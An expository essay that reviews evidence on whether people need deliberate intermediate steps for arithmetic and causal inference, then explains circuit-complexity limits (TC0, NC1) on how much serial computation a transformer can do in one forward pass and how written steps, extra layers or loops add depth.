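Shanks reanalysed the first experiment. Across all 42 participants, people read the correct answer 10.8 milliseconds faster than a wrong one, an effect of 0.45 standard deviations, and 34 of them scored above 50 percent on the awareness test. The 17 who stayed in the analysis were 15.2 milliseconds faster, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6.9 to 23.4. Their awareness scores were 0.785 standard deviations below the average for the whole group. Awareness and speed had a correlation of only 0.198,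 so regression to the mean predicts that their speed advantage should be below average by just

0.198 × 0.785 = 0.155 standard deviations

That is an advantage of about 7 milliseconds, barely inside the confidence interval. Shanks also simulated participants who could benefit from a hidden sum only to the extent that they were aware of it. Those whom the test classed as unaware still gained 10.9 milliseconds. The original result therefore cannot show that people solved sums they had not seen, although Shanks acknowledges that this does not prove that regression explains it.

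Retraction Watch's *Can we do math unconsciously?* (2017) recounts the confusing history of attempts to repeat the experiment. In 2016 Andrew Karpinski and colleagues reported the reverse of the original finding, with an effect for addition but not subtraction. Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann asked for the data and found an error in how Karpinski's team had calculated average response times. With the error corrected, the effects were close to zero (0.01 standard deviations for addition and 0.02 for subtraction), and the team retracted the paper. The republished version, *A direct replication* (Karpinski, Briggs and Yale, 2019), reported a weak effect for subtraction, again in a sample of 94 people. These results are weak support for such a surprising claim, because whether an effect appeared, and for which operation, changed with the analysis.

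Moors and Hesselmann also reanalysed Sklar and colleagues' data and found the evidence much weaker than it had looked. People with a number in mind usually read nearby numbers faster too, but the data contained no such pattern. Response times correctly indicated whether the visible number matched the hidden answer only 51 to 53 percent of the time.

A separate claim about unseen addition has not held up either. François Ric and Dominique Muller reported in 2012 that people could follow a hidden instruction to add two hidden digits. After a hidden "add" and a hidden 2 and 3, participants responded faster to a visible 5, but not when the hidden instruction was only to represent the digits. In *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*, Tal and Mudrik (2024) failed to reproduce the effect in two experiments, using three times as many trials and better tests of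 what participants had seen. They planned the first experiment to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a modest effect, and had to test 269 people to get the 126 they needed.

These failures are weaker evidence that unconscious calculation is impossible, because the participants' brains may never have identified the numbers. Hesselmann and Moors (2015) point out in *Definitely maybe* that continuous flash suppression greatly reduces activity in the early visual areas of the brain, so the brain may retain little more than loose visual features of a hidden sum.

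### Mental abacus users and calculating prodigies

If anyone can calculate without steps, it should be the people who calculate fastest. In several Asian countries, children learn to add on a physical abacus and then on an imagined one. Michael Frank and David Barner (2012) studied children in India who used this method. The children seemed to store the imagined abacus as a series of columns, each holding one digit, and could keep only about three or four columns in mind. Dealing with words at the same time disrupted their calculations less than it disrupted those of people without the training.

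Exact calculation therefore doesn't have to happen in words, which limits what one can conclude from the bilingual experiment. But calculating on an imagined abacus still produces intermediate results. A child who adds 27 and 15 this way moves beads from one arrangement to the next, just as on a real abacus, and many users move their fingers as they do it. The method changes the form of the steps and makes them easier to store.

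Famous mental calculators describe steps too. The psychologist Ian Hunter studied the mathematician Alexander Aitken, who found 123 × 456 by multiplying 123 by 45 to get 5,535 and by 6 to get 738, then adding 55,350 and 738 to get 56,088. Aitken then checked the answer by factorising it. Most people would need many more steps, because they do not immediately know what 123 × 45 is. Aitken gave this account afterwards, and people can be wrong about how they reached an answer, as Wason's card puzzle showed. Still, the procedure gives the right result, and it is hard to see how Aitken could have reached that result by recall alone.

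Mauro Pesenti and colleagues (2001) compared the brain activity of the German calculating prodigy Rüdiger Gamm with that of ordinary adults. Gamm used some brain areas that the others did not, including areas involved in long-term memory for events. The researchers concluded that he could store intermediate results in long-term memory and retrieve them quickly, while the others had to keep everything in working memory. This is evidence that Gamm stored intermediate steps better, not that he calculated without them. Because the study included only one prodigy, it can't show whether others do the same.

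### What practice changes

Practice can replace steps with recall. Gordon Logan and Stuart Klapp (1991) showed this with an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic in which A + 2 = C, because C comes two letters after A. At first people counted through the alphabet, and each additional letter added several hundred milliseconds to their response time. After about twelve sessions, the size of the number they were adding made almost no difference. When the researchers introduced new letters, people went back to counting. They had memorized the answers to particular problems rather than learned to count without steps.

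Ordinary addition is harder to interpret. In a classic study cited by Pinheiro-Chagas and colleagues, Groen and Parkman found that six- and seven-year-olds took about 410 milliseconds longer for each unit in the smaller number, as if they were counting up from the larger one. Adults took about 20 milliseconds longer per unit, which seemed too fast for counting. If adults recalled 19 answers out of 20 and counted the rest at a child's pace, the average would be 410 / 20, or about 20 milliseconds per unit. But adults may instead still be counting, only much faster and without noticing.

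Some psychologists argue that adults solve at least very small sums, such as 3 + 2, by rapid, unconscious counting. One of their main sources of evidence is an experiment in which 90 adults solved all 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9. Chen and Campbell (2017) criticise the evidence for this explanation in *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition*. If adults do count, practice speeds up the steps until they are no longer aware of them, whereas if they recall the answers, practice removes the need for the steps on familiar sums. Under either explanation, people still need intermediate operations to calculate an unfamiliar answer.

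Recall also has limits. There are 4,095 pairs of two-digit numbers, ignoring order, and a dedicated person might memorise all their products. There are about 40 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so a prodigy who multiplies them has to combine smaller results, even if practice has made many of those results easy to recall.

### Steps that nobody writes down

Most of these people calculated without paper, so exact calculation does not require written steps. Whether it requires silent steps is harder to establish. Experiments that mask digits on a screen test whether a person has to see the problem. They do not test whether someone who sees 17 × 24 has to be aware of the intermediate result 340 (17 × 20), because researchers cannot mask a thought.

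Abramovich and Goldfarb studied the intermediate result more directly. In one experiment, a problem such as 8 + 3 + 4 appeared for 150 milliseconds, and participants had to ignore it and say whether the next number was odd or even. They responded faster to 11, the sum of the first two numbers, than to an unrelated number, so 11 came to mind without any intention to calculate. But most adults know 8 + 3 by heart, so participants may have just recalled the sum, and there is no evidence that anyone went on to add the 4.

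In their other experiment the participants did have to finish the sum. They saw three digits one at a time, such as 4, 2 and 9, and then had to say whether 15 was the total and whether a certain digit had been among the three. They were wrong less than 2 percent of the time when asked about a digit that had not appeared, such as 7, but 18 percent of the time when asked about 6, the sum of 4 and 2. Their correct answers about the 6 also took 223 milliseconds longer. They had calculated the 6 themselves but sometimes remembered it as a digit they had read.

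## Does causal inference in people need deliberate steps?

People often seem to see what caused what at a glance, whereas most people need steps to work out 17 × 24. When one billiard ball hits another and the second rolls away, an onlooker doesn't have to work out why it moved. Other causal questions, such as whether a drug or a change of diet cured a patient, can take a lot of thought.

### Seeing a cause

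In the 1940s the psychologist Albert Michotte made animations to find out when people see causes. In the best-known one, a black square slides up to a stationary red square and stops on contact, and the red square immediately moves off at the same speed. Observers say the black square knocked the red one into motion, although they are only looking at shapes. Michotte called this the launching effect. According to *A comparative study of causal perception in Guinea baboons*, the impression disappears if the squares do not touch or if the red one pauses before it moves.

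*Michotte's research on perceptual impressions of causality* (White, 2025) reviews evidence that the impression arises in vision itself and not in later thought. Launches activate visual areas of the brain differently from similar displays that don't look causal, and babies of about six months react differently to the two. Pieter Moors and colleagues report in *Causal events enter awareness faster than non-causal events* that launches reached awareness sooner than non-causal displays under continuous flash suppression, the technique used in the disputed experiments on unseen sums.

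People also adapt to launches, much as staring at a waterfall makes still rocks seem to drift upwards afterwards. In *Visual routines for detecting causal interactions are tuned to motion direction*, Ohl and Rolfs (2025) showed eight observers 320 launches and then ambiguous events, in which one disc partly covered another before the second moved off. Before the launches, observers were equally likely to report a launch or a pass when the discs overlapped by 60 percent. Afterwards, this threshold fell to 40 percent for events in the same direction as the launches, but only to 55 percent for events in the opposite direction. The colours of the discs made little difference. If the observers had merely become stricter about what to call a launch, direction should not have mattered so much.

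The impression also conflicts with Newton's third law. The squares would exert equal forces on each other, but observers see only the black square act on the red one. White repeated or extended fourteen of Michotte's experiments with 100 students, confirmed only some of the findings, and got different results for the effect of a delay. The basic effect is still well established, and it doesn't require deliberation or a record of what usually happens when squares meet.

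### Guessing a cause

People also infer causes in stories through fast thinking. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman describes a story in which Fred's parents arrive late, the caterers are due soon, and Fred is angry. Readers immediately attribute Fred's anger to his parents' lateness, although the story doesn't include a reason for it.

Kahneman also describes two headlines from the day in 2003 when US forces captured Saddam Hussein. When bond prices rose, a news service linked the rise to the capture. Half an hour later prices had fallen, and the service linked the fall to the capture too. The capture doesn't explain much if it would explain either a rise or a fall. People thinking fast can evidently come up with a cause without comparing it with the alternatives.

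A person has to make that comparison to infer a cause from data. For example, they may have to decide which of several foods made a patient ill, or predict what would happen if the patient stopped eating one of them. *Perception Versus Knowledge of Cause and Effect in Children* suggests that children make some mistakes in causal reasoning because they struggle to coordinate the causes they perceive with what they know.

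### How a simple rule can discount a cause

Suppose a patient has an allergic reaction every time she eats prawns. One day she eats prawns with mango and has the same reaction. People who know about the earlier meals tend to think the mango is harmless, while those who know only about the combined meal suspect both foods. Psychologists call this blocking, because learning about the prawns seems to block learning about the mango. Leon Kamin discovered it in the late 1960s in animals that learned to fear signals that came before an electric shock.

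Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the standard associative explanation in 1972. In their model, every cue has a strength V, which measures how far it leads the learner to expect the outcome. After each event, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

ΔV = r × (λ − ΣV)

λ is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not, and ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present. Their difference measures how surprising the outcome was. The learning rate r depends on how noticeable the cue and the outcome are, and can be 0.5 for both foods.

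| Meal | Expected reaction (ΣV) | Surprise (λ − ΣV) | Prawns afterwards | Mango afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prawns | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Prawns | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Prawns | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0 |
| Prawns and mango | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 |

By the fourth meal the learner already expects a reaction, so the surprise is small and the mango gains only 0.0625. If the patient had eaten only the combined meal, the surprise would have been 1 and the mango would have gained 0.5, eight times as much.

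A learner that follows this rule keeps one number for each food. It doesn't need to remember particular meals, compare explanations or have any notion of a cause. McLaren, Forrest and colleagues (2014) point out in *Associations and Propositions* that even the sea slug *Aplysia* shows blocking. *Aplysia* learns by strengthening or weakening connections between neurons, so blocking doesn't require deliberation, though people may still deliberate to reach the same result.

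### How reasoning can discount it

In *The propositional nature of human associative learning* (2009), Mitchell, De Houwer and Lovibond argue that human associative learning, including learning about causes, is produced by high-level reasoning. They see no need for a separate mechanism that forms links automatically. An association between prawns and a reaction only makes a person think of one when they meet the other, whereas a proposition such as "prawns cause the reaction" can be true or false, and a person can reason from it.

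In *Reasoning Rats* (2006), Beckers, Miller and colleagues spell out the reasoning behind blocking. If prawns and mango both caused reactions, eating them together should cause a stronger reaction than eating prawns alone. The reaction was no stronger, so they cannot both be causes. Since prawns clearly cause a reaction, mango does not.

This argument works only if the effects of two causes add up and the reaction could have been stronger. People seem to take account of both conditions. Blocking largely disappears if they have already seen that two harmful foods together cause a reaction no worse than either causes alone. It also weakens if the reaction to prawns was already as severe as the scale allowed. The Rescorla–Wagner rule doesn't predict these changes, because the mango is equally redundant in every case.

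In 2003, Jan De Houwer and Tom Beckers tested whether the reasoning takes effort. Participants watched tanks cross a screen, saw which weapons fired and whether the tank exploded, and then rated how effective each weapon was. Meanwhile, they did a second task that was either easy or difficult. The difficult task weakened blocking but didn't change the ratings of the other weapons, which required only simpler learning. This suggests that blocking is not automatic.

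In a follow-up, 26 students played the same game while listening to tones. Some had the easy task of pressing a key whenever they heard a tone, and the others had the difficult task of choosing a key by the pitch of the previous tone. Students with the easy task gave the redundant weapon an average rating of 17 out of 100, compared with about 48 for comparable weapons that had not been paired with a known cause. Students with the difficult task gave average ratings of 41 and about 57, respectively.

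The difference in blocking between these small groups was not statistically significant, but the students' explanations differed. Eight of the 13 students with the easy task, but only one of the 13 with the difficult task, said they had discounted the weapon because the other one already accounted for the explosion. All nine rated the weapon at zero, compared with only one of the other 17. The nine could have invented the explanation afterwards, as people apparently do with Wason's card puzzle, but they had expressed unusual confidence in their ratings of that weapon before anyone asked them to explain.

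### The associative reply

McLaren and colleagues accept that people reason about causes in tasks like these, but argue that people also have a simpler associative system. To demonstrate this system, they had participants press a key to show which of two circles had just filled in, a task that gave them no reason to look for predictors. For some participants, a coloured square shown just beforehand helped to predict the circle, and they became faster after the predictive colours. For others, both the colour and the order of the previous circles helped to predict it, and they learned the sequence but showed no sign of having learned the colours.

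One cue had apparently interfered with learning about another, although neither group could say which colours were predictive. Their guesses were right 44 or 45 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. However, Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) found neither this competition between cues nor blocking in two large online studies. Their participants responded to colours, while words and shapes they didn't need to attend to predicted which colour would appear. It is therefore still unclear whether people discount redundant cues without trying to.

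Learning that contradicts sensible reasoning is better evidence for the associative system. When rats learn that a signal comes before two shocks, and then that the same signal together with a new one comes before a single shock, they come to fear the new signal. A sensible reasoner would conclude that the new signal prevents a shock. Le Pelley, Oakeshott and McLaren found a similar result in people who saw many cases of food allergy one at a time in random order. People who read a summary of the same cases did not make this mistake.

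In another experiment, an electric shock followed an image half the time, at random. After several images without a shock, participants increasingly expected one, as if it were overdue. Their skin's electrical response, a sign of arousal, instead grew weaker, as an associative rule predicts. McLaren and colleagues note that even Mitchell and colleagues have conceded this is some of the best evidence for two processes.

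Time pressure can also change what people learn about a cue. If prawns alone cause a reaction but prawns with mint do not, people with enough time conclude that mint prevents the reaction. Experiments in *Second-Order Conditioning and Conditioned Inhibition* suggest that people in a hurry instead treat a cue like mint as a cause, apparently because it has appeared alongside one. The same article cites Vadillo and Matute, who found that time pressure reversed blocking, so that people rated the redundant cue higher than the comparison cues. Neither reasoning nor the usual associative rule easily explains that reversal.

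Learning an association may also take effort. Schmidt, De Houwer and Besner (2010) found that people who were holding other material in memory did not learn which events went together. Participants needed memory both to store and to retrieve what they had learned. However, Evans and Stanovich class associative learning as Type 1, and De Houwer and Beckers's results fit this, since distraction did not impair the simpler ratings.

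### Learning across a gap

Causes often come some time before their effects, so a learner may have to keep the first event in mind until the second occurs. In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire tested whether people can do this without awareness. Participants watched a silent film while hearing two kinds of sound, one of which came before a puff of air to the eye. Some received delay conditioning, in which the sound was still playing when the puff arrived. Others received trace conditioning, in which a silence of half a second or a second separated the sound from the puff.

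Afterwards Clark and Squire asked the participants what they had noticed about the sounds and the puffs. When there was no gap between the sound and the puff, people learned to blink at the right sound whether or not they had noticed the connection, but when there was a gap, only those who had noticed it learned. Dehaene and Naccache conclude that the brain needs conscious access to keep the first event active across the gap.

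Later experiments have challenged this conclusion. Gabrielle Weidemann and colleagues (2016) combined two reaction-time tasks so that an image in one predicted an air puff in the other. Participants who didn't notice the connection didn't learn it, even when no gap separated the image from the puff. Telling people about the connection greatly increased their blinking, so awareness may matter for delay conditioning too.

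Anat Arzi and colleagues (2012) found that sleeping people can learn an association across a gap in time. They played tones to sleepers and then released pleasant or unpleasant smells. The sleepers began to sniff more strongly at tones that had preceded pleasant smells, and they still did so after waking, although they did not know they had learned anything. Conscious access therefore does not seem necessary for every kind of trace conditioning, though sniffing and blinking may depend on different mechanisms.

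In both kinds of conditioning, people learn only that one event follows another. A person who blinks at a tone has learned an association, which is the lowest of Pearl's three levels, and need not believe that the tone causes the puff.

### Seeing and doing

Pearl's second level, intervention, is a better test of causal inference. Steven Sloman and David Lagnado (2005) gave people short descriptions of machines in which parts A and B are both moving, and A's movement makes B move. Most people said that A would still move if somebody prevented B from moving. When told instead that B was not moving, most inferred that A had stopped too. B is motionless in both cases, but this is evidence about A only when nobody has intervened to stop B.

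Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005), in *Seeing Versus Doing*, tested whether people can make the distinction after learning from observation alone. In four experiments, participants observed data and learned how strongly events in a causal model were connected. They then made different predictions depending on whether they believed somebody had merely seen an event or had caused it. Their predictions also reflected the structure of the model and the strength of its connections. People can therefore make the distinction with unfamiliar material, as most already can with the barometer.

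Waldmann then helped test whether rats can make the same distinction. In *Causal reasoning in rats* (2006), Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues taught rats that a light came before a tone and, separately, that the light came before food. When the rats later heard the tone, they checked the food trough, as if they had inferred that the light had been on. Some rats then found a lever that produced the tone. After pressing it, they checked the trough less than other rats did when the tone played independently of their actions. Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, compare this to ringing your own doorbell, when the sound no longer signals a visitor.

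If rats can reason about interventions, the ability doesn't depend on language. But Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, offer a simpler explanation, which is that a rat busy with the lever has less opportunity to check the trough. Dwyer and Burgess (2011), in *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour?*, discuss the case in light of Lloyd Morgan's canon, the principle that one should not credit an animal with a higher mental process if a simpler one would explain its behaviour.

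Bowers and Timberlake reproduced the main result with 20 rats, but recorded more of the animals' behaviour, and in two-second periods instead of ten-second ones. The details fitted neither explanation well. Bowers and Timberlake suggest that a rat presses the lever when its motivation to feed is at a peak, and that this changes what it does next. On this view, the rats behave as a causal model predicts without using one, so correct behaviour is weak evidence of causal reasoning.

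### Children and the blicket detector

Young children can talk, but they have had little schooling and have less working memory than adults. Alison Gopnik, David Sobel and colleagues studied them with a "blicket detector", a box that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. In one experiment, two blocks together set off the detector, and then one of them set it off alone. Most four-year-olds said that the other block was not a blicket, while three-year-olds were less sure. When the block tested alone did not set off the detector, children of both ages said that the other one was a blicket.

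The original Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot produce the first of these judgments. With a learning rate of 0.5, the two blocks each have a strength of 0.5 after setting off the machine together. When the first block then sets it off alone, only that block's strength changes, because the rule updates only cues that are present. The second block stays at 0.5, yet the children now doubt that it sets off the machine. Later versions of the rule fix this by letting absent cues lose strength.

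The four-year-olds were also much more willing to call the uncertain block a blicket if they had seen that most blocks set off the machine. In another experiment, children who had only seen blocks added to the machine knew which one to remove to make it stop.

This kind of causal inference evidently does not require formal training or much working memory. Whether it requires deliberation is less clear, since the children could take their time, and four-year-olds are able to deliberate about two blocks. Results from adults suggest that it may need some effort. Aitken, Larkin and Dickinson (2001) found that a second task interfered more with adults' judgments when the evidence about one cause alone came after the combined evidence instead of before it. In that order, people have to revise an earlier judgment.

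### Errors that deliberation does not remove

Adults who have plenty of time still make systematic mistakes about causes. Many of these mistakes violate the Markov condition: once someone knows an event's direct causes, only its effects can add information about it. Someone who knows that the air pressure is low should therefore make the same storm forecast whatever the barometer reads. Bob Rehder taught people about invented causal systems in which one cause had several effects. Even when they knew that the cause was present, they thought one effect more likely if another had occurred.

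People also do too little explaining away, which means lowering their belief in one cause after learning that another was present. Suppose two infections each affect 20 percent of patients independently, either always causes a fever, and nothing else does. The chance that a patient has a fever is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The chance that a feverish patient has the first infection is therefore

0.20 / 0.36 = 0.56

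If a test then shows that the patient has the second infection, the fever is no longer evidence of the first, and the probability of the first should fall back to 0.20. Benjamin Rottman and Reid Hastie (2016) found that people usually lower their estimates much less than they should, and sometimes not at all.

Fernbach and Rehder (2013) attribute such errors to shortcuts: people simplify a causal system or leave out part of it to save effort. Rehder (2014) found that some participants seemed to treat causal links as if they had no direction, so that anything connected to an event made it more likely. Other researchers think the participants are less irrational than they look. Someone who suspects that the barometer and the storm share a second, unmentioned cause would be right to use the reading to predict the storm, even after learning the pressure.

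If shortcuts cause these errors, people in a hurry should make more of them. When Ivar Kolvoort and colleagues (2023) had people make causal judgments of this kind under time pressure, participants were less accurate overall and gave more cautious estimates, closer to the middle of the scale. But their violations of the Markov condition and their failures to explain away did not increase. Extra time therefore helps people estimate probabilities more accurately without reducing these two errors, and slow causal judgment may rely on much the same associations as fast judgment.

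### Where deliberation seems to matter

The role of deliberation is clearest when people rule out one possible cause because another accounts for the effect. Distraction weakens this inference but not simpler learning, and people who make the inference can usually describe it. However, sea slugs can get a similar result without reasoning, so this evidence only concerns how people usually make the inference in tasks with few cues.

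There is much less evidence about interventions. Waldmann and Hagmayer, and Sloman and Lagnado, showed that people can separate seeing from doing, but neither pair tested whether people could still do so under a memory load. Testing the dual-process prediction about distracted people and the barometer would require such an experiment.

Causal tasks are also harder to interpret than arithmetic. Few people could guess that 17 × 24 is 408, and Sackur and Dehaene could measure how long people took to use one result in the next operation. But many causal questions have only two possible answers, and people may already know the right one or reach it through an association. To detect an intermediate inference, an experimenter has to choose a case in which the association gives the wrong answer, as it does when somebody pushes the needle.

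## How much serial computation can a network do before it writes anything?

A person who adds eight numbers usually works down the list and keeps a running total. For 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6, the totals are 4, 8, 9, 14, 23, 25 and 31, which takes seven rounds. Adding in pairs takes three rounds. The first gives 4, 5, 14 and 8, the second gives 9 and 22, and the third gives 31. Doubling the length of the list adds only one round, so a million numbers need 20.

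The number of steps a person takes to solve a problem is therefore a poor guide to how many steps must happen in sequence. A network may be able to answer a long problem in one forward pass if enough of the work can happen in parallel.

### Which calculations shorten?

Pairing works for sums because the grouping does not change the total. It also works for some calculations that look strictly sequential. Suppose one instruction is "double it and add 7" and the next is "triple it and add 1". Together they turn x into

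3(2x + 7) + 1 = 6x + 22

Anyone can work out this combined rule without knowing x. A team could merge a long list of such instructions in pairs, keep merging the results in pairs until one rule remains, and apply that rule to the starting number.

Other chains are effectively short because some steps make all the earlier ones irrelevant. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studies a chain in which each step multiplies the current number by a new input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. If two inputs in a row are 10 and 25, the result is 26 whatever came before. If the divisor is a prime such as 53 and no input is zero, different numbers always give different results at each step, so the answer depends on the whole chain.

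Some calculations seem impossible to shorten. One example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a huge fixed number, and repeating. Merging two squarings into a fourth power does not help, because computing a fourth power still takes two squarings. Cryptographers know of no real shortcut without factorising the divisor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give planning as another example. Under widely believed conjectures, no shallow circuit can find the best plan in a standard model of decisions with uncertain outcomes.

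### TC0 and NC1

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the depth of a circuit has to grow as the input gets longer. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with the same depth for every input length. The number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length, such as its cube. Each gate can take any number of inputs and checks whether at least a given number of them are 1.

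In NC1, the depth may grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length, but each gate takes only two inputs. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, because a tree of two-input gates can replace one counting gate.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that in one forward pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only functions in TC0. Attention combines information from many positions through weighted sums, which counting gates can compute at constant depth. The rest of each layer works on a few short numbers at each position, which also takes only constant depth. Since the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the whole computation is constant too. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any design as parallel as the transformer will have a similar limit, and this parallelism makes it practical to train very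 large models.

Limited precision here means that each number inside the network has a bit length proportional to the logarithm of the input length. For an input of 2,048 tokens, 11 bits are enough to identify any position but far too few to hold the whole input. Without such a limit, a network could store an entire calculation in a single number, and earlier proofs that transformers can run any program relied on unlimited precision. If precision stays constant as the input grows, transformers fall within AC0, a smaller class whose gates cannot count, according to *LED* (2026).

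### Long multiplication fits inside TC0

Adding many numbers and multiplying two integers are both in TC0, so the theorem does not prove that models cannot do exact arithmetic without written steps.

A circuit can add two numbers without working through the columns one at a time, even in a sum like 9,999 + 1, where the carry from the last column changes every other column. A carry reaches a column if some column to its right produces one and all the columns in between pass it on. The circuit can check every such combination at once and then fill in all the digits together.

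The first steps of multiplication don't depend on each other. For 17 × 24, the partial products are 200, 40, 140 and 28, which add up to 408. Longer integers have more partial products, but a circuit can still compute them all in one round. It then has to add a long list of numbers, and adding them in pairs would take more rounds than TC0 allows.

Counting gates are faster. Suppose a circuit has to add a thousand binary numbers, written one under another. Each column contains at most 1,000 ones, so the circuit can write each count in ten binary digits, with the lowest digit in the column it counted. The lowest digits of all the counts form one number, the next digits form another, and so on, which leaves ten numbers with the same total. Repeating the process turns ten numbers into four, then three, then two, and the circuit adds the last two with the method for carries. A million numbers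 would become 20, then five, three and two, which takes no more rounds than a thousand. A refinement that treats several columns together keeps the number of rounds constant for inputs of any length.

The theorem therefore does not rule out a transformer that multiplies integers exactly in one pass. The AC0 bound does rule this out for integers of unlimited length. But in practice, a common 16-bit number format can represent every integer up to 2,048 exactly, which is enough for the columns of very long multiplications.

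### Tracking five cups

The standard example of a problem that seems to be outside TC0 is permutation tracking. Five different cups stand in a row, and the task is to read a long list of rearrangements and give the final order. Pairing works here too, because any two rearrangements combine into one, so a thousand take ten rounds. This puts the problem in NC1, but nobody knows how to solve it in a constant number of rounds.

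As *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) notes, David Barrington showed in 1989 that the problem of tracking five shuffled cups is complete for NC1, meaning that a simple procedure can translate any problem in NC1 into a list of rearrangements of five cups. A constant-depth solution to the cup problem would therefore solve everything in NC1 at constant depth, and the two classes would be the same.

The difficulty comes from the way order matters. Turning a 60-position dial forward by 7 and back by 3 gives the same result in either order, so a circuit only has to add up the turns. With three cups, swapping the first two and then the last two gives a different result from making the swaps in the reverse order. A more elaborate use of counting still works for four cups, but researchers know of no such method for five.

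Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 is larger than TC0, but this was still unproved in November 2026, when *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* treated it as an assumption. A proof would have to show that some problem in NC1 needs more than polynomially many gates at every constant depth, and *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) calls proving such bounds for TC0 a central open problem. According to *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026), the best lower bound for depth-three circuits with weights of moderate size is only about n^1.5 gates.

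AI recently settled a related question. In November 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, which separates two classes of problems for circuits that add and multiply. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof does not provide a way to separate the traditional classes, because circuits that use logic may be much more powerful than these.

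He and colleagues trained small transformers on a version of the cup problem with 60 possible arrangements, giving them the correct arrangement after every rearrangement. Without written steps, networks with two layers tracked about 8 rearrangements, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110, however long the list was. Each doubling of the layers almost quadrupled this number. The number per layer rose from about 4 to about 14, so the networks probably combined some rearrangements in parallel.

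These limits fit the conjecture but are weak evidence for it, since training might have missed a better method. Merrill and Sabharwal propose looking for a transformer that learns such a problem from easier cases and then solves harder ones perfectly, which would be a hint that the problem is in TC0 after all.

### Why a network may not learn what it could compute

A theorem about what transformers can compute concerns the best possible weights. Training has to find those weights through many small adjustments, and it may fail even when they exist.

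He and colleagues gave their networks two other problems with 60 possible states, both of which shallow circuits can solve. One was equivalent to the dial, and the networks solved it at a length of 128. The other combined a dial of five positions with certain rearrangements of four objects, and the networks were right only a quarter of the time. A network would get this score if it worked out the part of the answer that depends only on how often each move occurs, then guessed among the four remaining possibilities.

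Parity is an even simpler example. The task is to decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones, which a circuit can do by counting. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) describes an explanation by Hahn and Rofin (2024) for why transformers find it hard to learn. They measure how many single digits would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings. For parity, every digit does, so a string of 101 digits has a sensitivity of 101. If the task is instead to decide whether most of the digits are ones, flipping a digit matters only when the other 100 are evenly split. The chance of that is about 0.08, so the sensitivity is

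101 × 0.08 ≈ 8

Hahn and Rofin prove that a transformer computing a highly sensitive function is also highly sensitive to small changes in its weights. The weights that work are therefore isolated points, which training is unlikely to reach by gradual adjustment. The middle digits of a long product depend on most of the digits of both factors, so exact multiplication may be hard to learn for a similar reason.

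Liang and Pan's chain shows the same gap. Merging steps in pairs works for any divisor, but their small networks did worse when the divisor was prime and the networks could not ignore the early inputs.

### How written steps add depth

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem covers a single forward pass, so it no longer applies once a model can read its own output. Guhao Feng and colleagues (2023) showed that if TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial size can directly evaluate every arithmetic expression, because brackets may be nested to any depth. In this sense, evaluating a long expression with many nested brackets is harder than multiplying two enormous integers. They also showed that a transformer of constant size can evaluate all these expressions if it writes out the steps.

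Zhiyuan Li and colleagues (2024) gave a general method for evaluating any circuit with T gates, however deep. The model writes the output of one gate per token, computing each from the earlier values that feed into it. Each token requires only a shallow calculation, but after T tokens the model has evaluated the whole circuit.

How much written steps help depends on how their number grows with the length of the input. If it grows only with the logarithm of the length, the model stays in TC0, as *LED* notes. There are then so few possible texts that a shallow circuit could check all of them at once and pick the one the model would have written. With only two possible tokens, for example, an input of length 1,024 would allow ten written tokens, which makes 1,024 possible texts. A larger vocabulary allows many more texts, but their number is still polynomial in the input length.

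In a later paper (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can track the five cups, or any other system with a fixed number of states, if the number of steps it writes is proportional to the input length. With polynomially many steps, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Experiments by He and colleagues agree with the theory about the cups. Networks that wrote down the cups' positions after every rearrangement were always right on sequences up to length 128. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, which is no better than guessing.

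Networks also did no better than guessing when they wrote down only every second arrangement, or fewer, and so had to combine two or more rearrangements at a time. A lack of depth is unlikely to explain this failure, because four layers had been enough to track about 30 rearrangements in one pass when training supplied the answer at every position. The training method may be the cause.

He and colleagues also prove that the steps must be hard to produce. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of a problem's answers right by writing steps, while the best shallow circuit gets 2 percent. Then any shallow procedure that tries to imitate the model's steps will produce a distribution of texts that overlaps with the model's by at most 12 percent. On such problems, the model does real computation by writing the text, even if people cannot read it.

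### Logarithmic depth, loops and blank tokens

A network can also gain depth from extra layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) showed that a transformer whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length can track the five cups and determine whether a path connects two points in a network of links. If merging rearrangements in pairs took four layers per round, for example, 40 layers would be enough for 1,024 rearrangements and 80 layers for about a million. Under the theorem, a fixed network must still fail on long enough lists if the two classes differ, but one that had learned to merge in pairs might handle every list that people would give it.

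A looped transformer gets more depth from the same layers by running them repeatedly. If the number of loops is fixed, the model remains in TC0, but if the number grows with the logarithm of the input length, the model can track the cups.

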